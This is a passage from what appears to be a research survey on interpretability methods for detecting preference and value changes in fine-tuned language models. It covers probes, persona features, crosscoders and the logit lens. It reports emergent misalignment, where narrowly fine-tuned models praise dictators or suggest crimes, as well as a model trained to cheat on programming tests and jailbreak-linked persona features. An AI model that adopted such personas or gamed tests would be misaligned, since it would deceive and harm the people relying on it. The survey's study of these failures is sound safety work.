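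Real probes sometimes give reversed results, as Jayabahu's truth probe did when the model lied to the rival. In a further test, the probe's AUROC at the answer position was 0.000 in all eight matched pairs of models, whether rewards or something else had led them to lie. Jayabahu cautions that such a result depends on the combination of model, prompts and probe, so it doesn't show that training applied a reflection to the activations.

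### Drift under alignment training

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 use such measures to track the effects of training. "Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment" divides the fall in CKA on harmful prompts by the fall on harmless ones to help separate safety-specific changes from general ones. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the ratio was between 1.45 and 2.27 in layers 20 to 26 and slightly below 1 in layers 12 to 16. Some early layers had ratios as high as 2.21, but their activations had hardly changed, so those ratios were mostly noise. The same control would suit a preference edit, with targeted options in place of harmful prompts.

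Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) come closer to studying values in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*. They trained four chat models on mathematics and programming, then measured refusal, sycophancy, power-seeking and other behaviours. Supervised fine-tuning shifted the scores by 5.0 percentage points on average, and reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers shifted them by 1.5. They also tracked the activation directions for seven of these behaviours. The absolute correlation between movement in the directions and change in behaviour was as high as 0.95.

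Their checkpoints show a limit of this correlation. During fine-tuning, some behaviours moved away from the starting point and then partly recovered, while the model's internal representations kept moving further from the original model's. The distance between the representations therefore does not measure how much the model's preferences have changed.

More drift is not always worse, either. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-8B as a reward model, penalizing drift from the original model at several strengths. The best version drifted less than versions trained without the penalty, but it was not the one that drifted least.

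### What MENTIS measures

*MENTIS* (Saha, Raina and colleagues, 2026) compares instruction-tuned models with preference-aligned ones, which have been through a further stage such as DPO. It covers models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from four families, using 20,439 prompts grouped by concepts such as justice, peace and war. The paper defines a "belief" as a direction in the activations that makes a particular continuation more probable.

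Their main score is *torsion*, which measures how much activations turn from one layer to the next. For a prompt with T tokens, let C be the centred table of activations at one layer and C′ the table at the next. The researchers compute

M = CᵀC′ ÷ T and S = (M − Mᵀ) ÷ 2,

and take ‖S‖ as the torsion. If a layer only stretched the activations along their main axes, M would be symmetric and the torsion would be 0. Turning them generally raises it.

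Preference alignment changed torsion more for concepts that Saha and colleagues classed as normative than for factual ones (1.74 against 1.47 on their scale). But the largest change was for war, which they had classed as factual. Safe prompts changed more than unsafe ones in all four families, which is hard to explain if alignment only adds a refusal filter. The score varied between concepts much more than CKA did.

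Saha and colleagues report very small changes, of 0.002 to 0.008 against a baseline of about 0.97 to 0.99, or less than 1 per cent. Numerical error does not explain them, because comparing a model with itself gave a change of less than 0.0001. A more serious problem is that their appendix lists the same checkpoint as both the instruction-tuned and the preference-aligned model for Mistral and for Llama. The list is probably wrong, because they report clear changes for both families, and comparing a model with itself would have given almost none. Until someone corrects it, OLMo is the only family for which the appendix names two different checkpoints.

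Saha and colleagues also looked for the layers where torsion changed most, and found them at layers 29 to 30 in OLMo and Tülu, around layer 20 in Llama and around layer 14 in Mistral. Llama has 32 layers, and its peak varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 13.4 layers, so layer 20 is a poor guide to where the peak falls on a given prompt. They suggest these layers as starting points for patching, but acknowledge that they did not test whether the layers cause any behaviour.

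Like CKA, torsion can miss a reversal of preferences. If training mirrored b at two neighbouring layers, M would become RMR, where R is the reflection, and S would become RSR. Some entries of S would change sign, but all would keep their size, so ‖S‖ would stay the same. The model could reverse every preference without changing its torsion at those layers. A rise in torsion for "justice" is evidence that training changed how the model processes text about justice, but it does not show whether the model now favours just outcomes more, less or as much as before.

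### From drift to a change in values

A researcher needs a direction with a known meaning to learn which way values moved. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels tracked the values that Olmo-3-7B-Instruct expressed over its post-training. Safety-related values became stronger during supervised fine-tuning and weaker during DPO. They also predicted the changes during DPO without running the training, by measuring how far the differences in activations on the DPO examples pointed along directions for particular values. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.741.

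Unlike CKA and torsion, the method predicts the sign of a change as well as its size. But it works from the training data, so its success shows that the data pushed the model towards certain values. It does not show whether DPO changed the model's encoding of those values or only how later layers use that encoding.

Behaviour alone doesn't show whether a model's old valuation is still in place after post-training. *Value Drifts* (2025) measured how often models took a supporting or opposing stance as post-training went on. In Llama-3-3B, DPO towards support raised the average probability of a supporting stance to 0.53. DPO towards opposition, a stance the model rarely took beforehand, only partly shifted its answers and left support at 0.46. The model could have resisted because the old valuation was still in place, or the training could have been too weak to move the answers further. Steering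 the checkpoints from before and after training along the original model's stance direction, as Du and colleagues did for truth, would test whether the later layers still use it.

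## Persona features found by comparing models before and after narrow fine-tuning

Model diffing tries to split the change that training made into many small parts and describe each one, unlike a similarity score such as CKA. Researchers have applied it most thoroughly to models that became harmful after training on a narrow task. In those models, many of the important parts represent types of character, such as villains and sarcastic advisers, which raises the question of whether training changed the model's values or the character it plays.

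### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose replies contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as praise for dictators and suggestions to commit crimes. This spread from a narrow bad habit to general bad behaviour is called *emergent misalignment*. The rate depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues saw misaligned answers in 20 per cent of samples on eight selected questions and in 6 per cent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. When they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

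Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same spread with other kinds of training data. (This OpenAI team is not the Wang and colleagues who measured revealed preferences.) They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and used GPT-4o to write correct and incorrect answers. Fine-tuning on incorrect answers in any subject made the model broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model fine-tuned on incorrect car maintenance answers suggested "Rob a bank" and "Start a Ponzi scheme".

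Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning. Its only training signal was a score from a grader that rewarded bad answers, so it had no examples to copy. Some of the trained models mentioned playing a "bad boy persona" in their reasoning. Wang and colleagues suggest that this weak signal could produce a broad change because the model already had a representation of that kind of behaviour.

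### Ranking two million features

To look for that representation, the team used a *sparse autoencoder*. It has a large dictionary of directions, each of them a *feature*, and it rewrites an activation h as

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where b is a constant, dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is its strength. Training adjusts the directions so that the sum stays close to h while only a few strengths differ from zero. For example, if the dictionary contains d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), it would rewrite the activation (2.2, 1.6) as one unit of d₁ plus two units of d₂. Researchers then work out what a feature represents by reading the texts on which it is strongest.

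Wang and colleagues' autoencoder had 2.1 million features, up to 64 of which could be active on any token. They trained it on the middle layer of the base version of GPT-4o, using 136 billion tokens of the model's pretraining data. They then applied it unchanged to GPT-4o before and after each fine-tuning. In effect, each feature is a probe trained on one model and used on another. This method can detect that a direction from the base model has become more active, but it has no feature for a direction that fine-tuning created.

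The comparison had four steps:

1. They measured the average strength of every feature on 44 prompts that tend to draw out misaligned answers, in the original model and in nine misaligned ones.
2. They ranked the features by how much their average strength had risen, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features, took the 40 that caused the most misalignment, and adjusted the strength for each so that no more than 10 per cent of the answers were incoherent. Ten features remained. Steering the misaligned models away from these features reduced their misalignment.
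4. They read the texts that activated each of the ten.

The third step tests whether a feature influences the answers, which a rise in strength alone cannot show.

The most effective feature, number 10 in the ranking, was named the "toxic persona" feature. In pre-training text, it was strongest on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it was strongest on attempts to make the model break its rules, particularly by asking it to play a character without limits. The feature's peak strength separated these role-play prompts from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other kinds of rule-breaking prompts with an AUROC of 0.93. Steering the original model with the feature produced answers in the style of a comically evil villain. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

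Wang and colleagues also tested why training would strengthen this feature. They steered the original model with it and measured the fine-tuning loss without doing any training. The loss fell on every set of incorrect advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice. Playing a bad character makes incorrect advice more probable, so training can easily reduce the loss by strengthening this feature, and the model picks up the character's other habits too.

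### Prediction and reversal

The increase in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones, but this is weaker evidence because the feature ranking had used nine of the same misaligned models. Mixed datasets provide better evidence. When 5 per cent of the training examples contained insecure code or bad health advice, the feature was already clearly stronger, although the models still scored zero for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared only when bad examples made up 25 per cent of the health data or 75 per cent of the code data. The feature also increased in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive in others.

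The feature does not detect every harmful change. Fine-tuning on answers written by people made some models incoherent and misaligned without activating the feature much. Wang and colleagues think this was a different effect.

Reversing the misalignment took few examples. The team further trained the model that had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code, using only 140 new examples (35 steps of four). Secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1 per cent, and good health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent. According to the abstract, reversal takes "a few hundred" benign samples.

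The recovery was incomplete in two ways that the main score did not show. Some behaviours in a wider set of harmful ones had not returned to their original rates after 180 steps. The model that recovered through health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one that recovered through secure code. Its toxic persona feature fell but stayed above its original level, so its activations still carried some trace of the first training even though its answers looked almost normal.

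### Subtracting a harmless fine-tune

Comparing a fine-tuned model with the original mixes two changes. A model trained on bad medical advice has learned something about being harmful and also a great deal about medicine. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, separated them with a control. They trained one copy of a model on harmful answers and another on good answers from the same domain, then computed

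Δᵢ = (average strength of feature i in the harmful copy) − (average strength of feature i in the benign copy).

With made-up numbers, the calculation works like this:

| Feature | Original | Benign medical copy | Harmful medical copy | Harmful − original | Harmful − benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical vocabulary | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Character without limits | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
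| Safety warnings | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.3 |

Medical vocabulary looks like the biggest change when the harmfully trained model is compared with the original. Subtracting the benign copy removes that change and leaves the character feature. Subtraction can also mislead, as the last row shows. The harmful training did not affect safety warnings, but they seem weaker after subtraction because the benign training strengthened them. Recording each feature in all three models avoids this mistake.

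Vetter and colleagues applied the control to four open models with between 7 and 27 billion parameters, in medicine, law and security. The harmful copies gave misaligned answers 17 to 35 per cent of the time, and the benign copies at most 0.42 per cent. Even after the subtraction, most of the 200 features with the largest increases had no obvious connection to alignment and concerned things such as the structure of a conversation. But in every model, features for jailbreaks (prompts that try to make a model break its rules), sarcasm, manipulation and role-play had risen, and features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity had fallen.

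The researchers chose 126 candidates by reading descriptions of the features, and 25 of them caused misalignment when used for steering. Steering with the strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" feature in Gemma-3-27B, produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent after fine-tuning that model. The researchers also steered three of the models with 50 features each, picked at random from the same top 200. These averaged at most 0.2 per cent misaligned answers, against 2.2 to 4.6 per cent for the chosen features. The size of a feature's rise did not predict how well it steered, so a list of only the biggest changes would include many features with no effect on behaviour.

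The control would suit the citizens' assembly experiment of Mazeika and colleagues, whose training questions all had the same forced-choice format. A researcher could train a second copy of the model on the same questions, with the original model's preferred letter as the right answer. This copy would see the same topics and format without being trained to reorder its preferences. The targets would have to be letters rather than the original model's probabilities, which the copy would already match. Features that differ between the two copies might then reflect the change in preferences.

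### Features that only look new

A fixed dictionary from the original model cannot show what fine-tuning added. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) introduced *crosscoders*, which learn one dictionary from two models together. Both models process the same text, and the crosscoder combines their activations into a single list of feature strengths. It then reconstructs each model's activation from that list, using a separate set of directions for each model. Each feature i thus has one strength fᵢ and two directions, dᵢ(original) and dᵢ(edited).

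The lengths of the two directions show which model has the feature. If both are long, the models share the feature. If the original model's direction has a length near zero, the feature seems to be new. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base version. The features fell into three clear groups, with four to five thousand specific to each model and almost all the rest shared. Most of the model-specific features had no obvious interpretation. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, later found that these features tend to be active on many texts and to mix several meanings.

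Almost all the shared features pointed in the same direction in both models, but for a few thousand the two directions had a very low or negative correlation. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way, though they did not investigate. A reversed valuation would produce the same pattern. In the mirrored example, where training turned every (a, b) into (a, −b), a crosscoder could use one value feature with the direction (0, 1) in the original model and (0, −1) in the edited one. The two directions have equal lengths, so a researcher who compared only lengths would classify the feature as shared and miss that every preference had reversed.

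The original training method also makes shared features look new. Besides the reconstruction error, the loss contains a penalty that keeps the number of active features small. For each feature it is

λ × fᵢ × (length of dᵢ(original) + length of dᵢ(edited)),

where λ sets how strong the penalty is. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identified two ways in which this goes wrong.

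One error that can make a crosscoder treat a shared concept as unique to one model is called *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a concept has size 0.2 in the original model's activation and 1.0 in the edited model's. If the crosscoder reconstructs a size m as s, the loss is (m − s)² + λs, which is lowest at s = m − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the crosscoder reconstructs the edited model's 1.0 as 0.8 and the original model's 0.2 as 0. The concept now looks unique to the edited model, although training only made it five times as strong.

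The other problem is *latent decoupling*. If a concept has a length of 1 in both models, the penalty for a single shared feature with strength 1 is λ × (1 + 1). The penalty for two separate features, one for each model, is the same, λ × 1 + λ × 1. Because the penalty doesn't favor the shared feature, the crosscoder may show one concept disappearing and another appearing. Minder and colleagues found pairs of this kind whose directions had a cosine of 1.

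*Latent scaling* checks whether a feature is really new by finding the multiple β of it that best fits each model's activations. The ratio β(original) ÷ β(edited) is near 0 for a new feature and near 1 for one equally present in both models. In the shrinkage example, the best multiples of the reconstructed 0.8 are 0.25 for the original model and 1.25 for the edited one. The ratio is therefore 0.2, which matches the concept's true relative size in the original model.

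The researchers then compared the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B. The standard crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed unique to the chat model, but most of them failed the check. A different rule, BatchTopK, avoids most of the problem. It keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text and has no penalty on length. The features this version labelled chat-only were usually specific to the chat model. To test whether they mattered, the researchers added groups of them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. The half whose lengths differed most between the two models closed 50 per cent of the gap to the chat model's predictions over the first nine tokens, compared with 6 per cent for the other half.

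Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a feature that training created from an old one that now responds to different texts. This is the important remaining problem for a preference edit, because a model that used to value kayaks and now values books might use the same feature for both, and that feature could appear new in the crosscoder.

### What Delta-Crosscoder changes

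Crosscoders also tend to miss small changes. If an activation has a length of 100 and narrow fine-tuning shifts it by 5, a crosscoder that doesn't capture the shift has a squared error of 25, or 0.25 per cent of the activation's squared length. It can lower its loss more by describing common features of the text a little better. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) changes the method so that the shift itself is a training target.

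The extra loss is the squared error in predicting Δ, the edited model's activation minus the original's. In the example above, ignoring the shift would now leave 100 per cent of that loss. The method also reserves 20 per cent of the dictionary's features for what the models share. These features can't be used to predict Δ, so only the remaining features can explain the difference. The method still allows more shared features than other features to be active on each text, because there is more shared content to describe.

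Both models answer general prompts to produce the training texts, and both then process every answer. The texts show the edited model's habits, which helps bring out the difference between the models, while the comparison still uses identical words. If each model processed only its own answers, a feature for toxic speech could become more active just because the edited model had written toxic speech, whether or not its internal representations had changed.

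Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten narrowly fine-tuned models. Six had emergent misalignment, two had learned false facts, one played a game in which it hid a secret word, and one had learned to express a love of cats. The method found features that influenced the trained behaviour in all ten. An earlier design with reserved shared features succeeded on six, and plain BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five. When the two models were identical, the method showed no false difference between them, as the relative lengths of all the non-shared features lay between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal.

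Kassem and colleagues chose which features to examine by relative length, so their method would still miss features that point in opposite directions in the two models. Such a feature would help to predict Δ, but its lengths in the two models would be equal, so it would not reach the top of the list.

The misaligned models each had one feature that increased harmful answers and another that controlled refusals. Steering the original model with the harmful-answer feature made it misaligned too, which suggests that it was already capable of this behaviour before fine-tuning.

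The cat model is the closest case here to a preference edit. Researchers had trained it to love cats using number sequences that never mentioned them. Kassem and colleagues found a feature that was active on similar number patterns and on words about cats. When they steered the edited model away from this feature, it said it had no favourite animal. When they steered the original model towards it, that model expressed affection for animals in general, including dogs and elephants. The feature therefore seems to carry only part of the trained preference. The specific attachment to cats must come from other changes in the edited model, or from how its later layers use this feature.

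### Traces in unrelated text

A much simpler method also works on models like these, but the reason it works should make researchers cautious about applying the results to other models. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, unrelated to the fine-tuning, through a model before and after it was fine-tuned. They calculated the difference in middle-layer activations and averaged it over the samples at each of the first five tokens.

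They read the average difference in two ways. First, they inserted it into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word, and looked at which words the model produced. For the cat-loving model, the top words included "cat" and "kitty". Second, they steered the edited model with the difference while it answered everyday requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a steered model that had been trained on risky financial advice began to promote high-growth stocks.

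The team tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They gave the results to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to identify the subject of each model's training. The agent identified the broad subject in 91 per cent of cases after asking the models five questions. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39 per cent of cases after asking 50 questions.

The researchers think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking regardless of the text. To test this, they replaced the edited model's activation along the difference with the original model's. The loss on the training data rose in all three models tested, so the shift had been helping there. In two of the three, the loss on ordinary text fell, which means the shift had made their predictions on that text worse.

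Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace. One ordinary example for every ten training examples weakened it a lot, and with equal amounts the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. The mixing also made the models learn the false facts less well, most clearly in Llama. Broad training, the kind that turns a base model into a chatbot, left little or no readable trace. So model diffing may work less well after ordinary post-training, where the data covers many subjects and goals, than its success on narrowly trained models suggests.

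A trace of this kind also says little about value, even when it is strong. It is close to a constant shift, and a probe with weights w gives a shifted activation the score

w·(h + δ) = w·h + w·δ.

Every option's score changes by the same amount, w·δ, so the ranking stays the same. In the two-number example, adding 3 to the first number of both options changes X from (2, 1) to (5, 1) and Y from (1, 3) to (4, 3), and the model still picks X. In a real network, a constant shift could change some choices because the later layers are not linear. Even so, a researcher who finds that training on preference questions made a "public policy" feature stronger everywhere can infer the topic of the training but not which policies the model now favours.

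The feature rankings of Wang and colleagues share this weakness because they average over prompts. A feature that rose equally on every prompt can have the same average change as one that rose on some and fell on others. For a preference edit, the researcher should record each feature's change for each option, then check whether the changes are largest for the options whose utilities changed most. The penalty that Mazeika and colleagues placed on activation changes in ordinary text would probably suppress the constant trace in their edited model, much as mixing did here. The model would then be harder to diff but a better test of whether diffing can find a change in value.

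### New values or an existing character

If training makes a toxic persona feature stronger, the model's values may have changed. Alternatively, the model may already have been able to represent many characters, each with its own values, and training changed which one the model plays by default. Either would change the model's choices. But if training selected another character, the original character's valuations should still be in the model, and turning down the persona feature should bring them back into use.

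Several findings favour the view that narrow fine-tuning selects a persona the model already has. The toxic persona feature comes from a dictionary that Wang and colleagues built before any harmful fine-tuning, and steering with it is enough to make the original model misaligned. A few dozen steps of benign training largely undo the misalignment, which would be surprising if harmful training had rebuilt the model's values. Vetter and colleagues reach a similar view from a different experiment. Fine-tuning on web documents that strongly activated the persona features did not produce coherent misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on the same documents did, at rates of up to 10 per cent. They suggest that fine-tuning "binds" a character from pre-training to the assistant's role, and that the question-and-answer format may help.

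Nadaf ran the most direct causal test, in Qwen2.5-14B. The test passed the same replies through the untouched model twice, once after a description of a reckless speaker and once after a description of a careful one. Since the replies were identical, the activations differed only because of who was supposed to be speaking. These differences gave overlapping sets of directions across four unrelated subject areas. Deleting these directions from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while deleting random directions had no effect. Adding them to the untouched model made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned.

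The deletion also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have worked by preventing learning from the training data in general. The result shows that the model needs these directions to learn to give bad advice, but not that they make bad advice spread to other subjects. Nadaf's own fine-tunes also failed to reproduce the contrast that made intent seem important. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, and models trained on the same code with an educational purpose did so 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time.

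Most of the evidence against a single existing character is that results differ between training datasets. Wang and colleagues found that different datasets strengthened different features and led to different kinds of harm. For instance, obviously bad advice activated a feature for sarcasm in fiction, and subtly bad advice activated one for understatement. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on six kinds of harmful data and asked each model whether a description of an aligned AI or a misaligned one fitted it better. Models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned description in 96 to 100 per cent of trials. Models trained on insecure code or on bad legal or security advice never did, although they answered 65 to 97 per cent of the test questions harmfully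 at least once in ten attempts.

This does not refute selection, because a villain who consistently describes himself as harmless is still a possible character, but "the evil persona" is too simple a description. In a preliminary analysis, Weckauff and colleagues also found that the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-description were nearly at right angles. That is weak evidence that the model represents them separately, for the same reasons that low cosines were misleading among the persona probes of Gilg and colleagues.

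*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that training may also damage the model's ability to keep its characters distinct. If so, turning down the toxic feature would not fully restore the original character, because the training would have made that character less distinct too.

Selection of an existing persona better explains why emergent misalignment spreads so widely and reverses so easily, but the incomplete recoveries suggest that it is not the full explanation. A deliberate preference edit also may not work the same way. A preference for one policy over another need not match any character already represented in the model, and the experiment on cats found only a broad fondness for animals in the original model.

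None of these studies fitted utilities to forced choices, so they cannot show whether the old valuation survives. A researcher could test this by combining their methods with those of Gilg and colleagues, eliciting utilities from the original model, from the fine-tuned model, and from the fine-tuned model while steering it away from the persona feature. If steering restored the original ranking across all kinds of tasks, including those unrelated to harm, training would have mainly selected a character. If the harmful answers stopped but the ranking stayed changed, the model's valuation would have changed separately from the feature. The researcher would also need to steer the original model by the same amount as a control, since pushing any model away from toxic characters could itself change its preferences.

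## Six preference-training methods compared layer by layer

Several of the model-diffing studies compared activations at a single middle layer. Comparing every layer can show whether an edit acts in the layers that work out how favourable an option is, or only in the layers that turn the result into an answer. Most layer-by-layer studies so far cover ordinary preference training, which teaches a model to write replies that raters like.

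### Locating an edit by depth

A researcher can locate a preference edit by fitting a probe at each layer of the original model and applying it unchanged to the same layer of the edited model. On pairs of options where the choice changed, the two models' readings should agree up to some layer and then diverge. The table gives made-up readings for a 40-layer model that picked X before the edit and Y after it. Each reading is the probe's score for X minus its score for Y.

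| | Original model | Edit to layers 11–20 | Edit to layers 31–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe reading at layer 10 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Probe reading at layer 20 | +1.0 | −0.7 | +1.0 |
| Probe reading at layer 30 | +1.2 | −0.9 | +1.2 |
| Choice | X | Y | Y |
| Choice after copying in the original's layer-20 activations | X | X | Y |
| Choice after copying in the original's layer-40 activations | X | X | X |

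Divergence that starts in early layers suggests that training changed the value encoding, while a later start suggests that the encoding survived and later layers use it differently, either by remapping outputs or by switching to a different axis.

The last two rows show a check that does not use a probe. Copying the original model's activations at one layer into the edited model undoes the edit's effects up to that layer. The edited model's remaining layers then process the copied activations. If the old choice returns, the edit acts at or before that layer.

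In practice, readings will differ slightly at every layer, because researchers usually train adapters throughout the model. The pairs where the model's choice stayed the same show how much of the difference is ordinary drift.

### The logit lens

The *logit lens* needs no fitted probe. It takes the model's final step, which turns an activation into token scores (logits), and applies it at a middle layer. If u(A) and u(B) are the weights that produce the scores for the tokens "A" and "B", and N is the rescaling that the model applies first, the lens reading for an activation h is

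(u(A) − u(B)) · N(h).

A positive reading means the model would answer "A" if it stopped at that layer. Suppose the difference in weights is (1, −1) and the rescaling has no effect. An activation of (2, 0.5) at layer 30 gives a reading of 1.5, which favours "A". If the last layers add (0, 2.5), the final activation is (2, 3), the reading is −1, and the model answers "B". A researcher who saw this pattern in the edited model, and readings that steadily favoured "A" in the original, would suspect that the edit changed the late layers.

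The lens shows the answer as it forms, whereas a preference probe measures a valuation, so their results can differ at different layers. According to *PatchLens*, later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highest at layer 10, and the model may rely on information that never appears as a top-ranked token.

The lens also tends to produce gibberish in early layers, whose activations are not yet in the format that the final conversion requires. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a remedy called the *tuned lens*, which adds a translation at each layer, trained to match the model's final output as closely as possible. To compare two models, a researcher should train the translations on the original model and reuse them on the edited one. Translations trained on the edited model would be fitted to its new answers, so they could show the new choice in layers that the edit never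 changed.

Even a tuned lens may detect a change only at a later layer than the one where it first appears. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested the ordinary lens on Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. The lens's accuracy was zero up to layer 15 on all five kinds of task and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. With the tuned lens, this rise came only two to five layers earlier. On one kind of task, a non-linear probe could detect the relevant information at layer 1, but the lens could not until layer 19.

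Two variations are useful for comparing models. One applies the lens to the difference between the two models' activations to show which words the edit promotes. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* gave such word lists to its AI investigator. The other, from *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), retrains only the final conversion of the unaligned model to imitate the aligned model. The changes this reproduced mostly involved stylistic words. If the same procedure reproduced an edited model's new choices, output remapping would be enough to explain them, though the edit might still have worked in another way.

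### Depth and position in the prompt

An early change in the weights does not always change the encoding. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six open-weight base models with their post-trained versions on a task with known answers, judging whether a German text was written by a person or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked them in the wrong order. Post-training made the answers worse on average.

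Checkpoints from each stage of training were available for two of the models. Laubrock used *stitching*, which joins the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another, and found that the weights responsible for the change were in the early layers. He then copied activations between checkpoints at selected tokens. From the middle layers onwards, the change was in the activations for the tokens after the text, which contained the question, and not in those for the text itself. The early layers seem to have changed how the model processes the question, and with it how the model uses what it knows about the text, although their depth alone would suggest a changed encoding.

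In another experiment, which comes close to a deliberate edit, Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgements of news texts to otherwise identical fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages and became inverted on chat messages, while the probes on the text tokens changed little. This small amount of training mostly changed the answers and had little effect on the encoding.

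In a preference experiment, the researcher should therefore record the readings by token as well as by layer. If the models diverge at the tokens that describe an option, training has probably changed how the model encodes that option. If they diverge only at the tokens after both options, training may have changed how the model compares them. This division is imperfect because the model may form some of its valuation of each option at the later tokens. Gilg and colleagues, for example, read Gemma's preferences from the end of the user's message.

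### Where a choice is readable and where it forms

The layer where a probe works best may not be the layer where the edit is. In the persona experiments on Gemma, the probe and steering worked best at different layers, and other studies have found larger gaps between the two.

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, probed and steered emotions in three models that handle text, sound and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, probing was most accurate at layer 27, the last layer. Steering there towards joy raised the average joy score of the model's text by 0.02, the same as steering in a random direction. Steering at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 together raised it by 0.55. The researchers call this a 26-fold gap, but it compares one layer with four. Steering at layer 18 alone raised the score by 0.15, about seven times the effect at layer 27. In another of the three models, the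 best layer for probing instead came before the best layer for steering.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows how this can happen in a vision model that counts objects. In the middle layers, the parts of the activations corresponding to the objects affected the answer, although probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the same parts, but changing them did not affect the answer because the model had already moved the information elsewhere.

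A failed intervention at the probe's best layer is also only weak evidence that the model ignores the information the probe detects. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered along a probe's direction at a single layer, chosen for the probe's accuracy, and the effect faded within a few layers. When it steered over a range of layers, the effect reached the output. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of syntax, steering along a probe's direction changed nothing at any strength, but patching at the same layer had an effect, which differed between base and instruction-tuned models.

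*Not Just RLHF* (2026) is an example of a fuller search. It studied how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gives in when a panel of other agents presses it towards a different answer. The study changed only the prompt, not the weights, but the same steps would suit an edited model.

1. The researchers fitted probes on multiple-choice questions without pressure and applied them unchanged to questions with pressure. At the final layer, accuracy fell to 18.75 per cent under one kind of panel and 1.5 per cent under another. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so the activations favoured other answers instead of merely losing the original one.
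2. They applied the logit lens and found that the change first appeared at layer 17.
3. They copied activations from the run without pressure into the run with pressure. Copying at layers 10 to 12 had no effect, and the old answers began to return at layer 14. Copying at layer 18 or any later layer closed 96.8 per cent of the gap.

The change therefore appeared three layers later with the lens than with patching. A researcher using only the lens would have missed some of the layers where the answer changed.

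### Six methods, three small models

Sinha and colleagues made the broadest comparison of preference-training methods. They started with three chat models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B, and trained low-rank adapters for each with DPO and five other methods:

- PPO (proximal policy optimization) is the reinforcement-learning procedure, with a separate reward model, that DPO was designed to replace.
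- GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples several replies to each prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average.
- SimPO (simple preference optimization) resembles DPO without the frozen reference copy. It compares the average log-probability per token of the two replies and aims for a fixed margin between them.
- ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) adds a penalty for the rejected reply to ordinary supervised fine-tuning.
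- KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) learns from single replies labelled good or bad, without pairs.

All the training data came from UltraFeedback. For each pair of replies, Sinha and colleagues subtracted the activation at the end of the rejected reply from the activation at the end of the chosen one. (In their appendix, they say they used the last token of the prompt, but both replies follow the same prompt, so the difference there would always be zero.) For every layer of every model, they then trained a probe to tell these differences from the same differences with their signs reversed.

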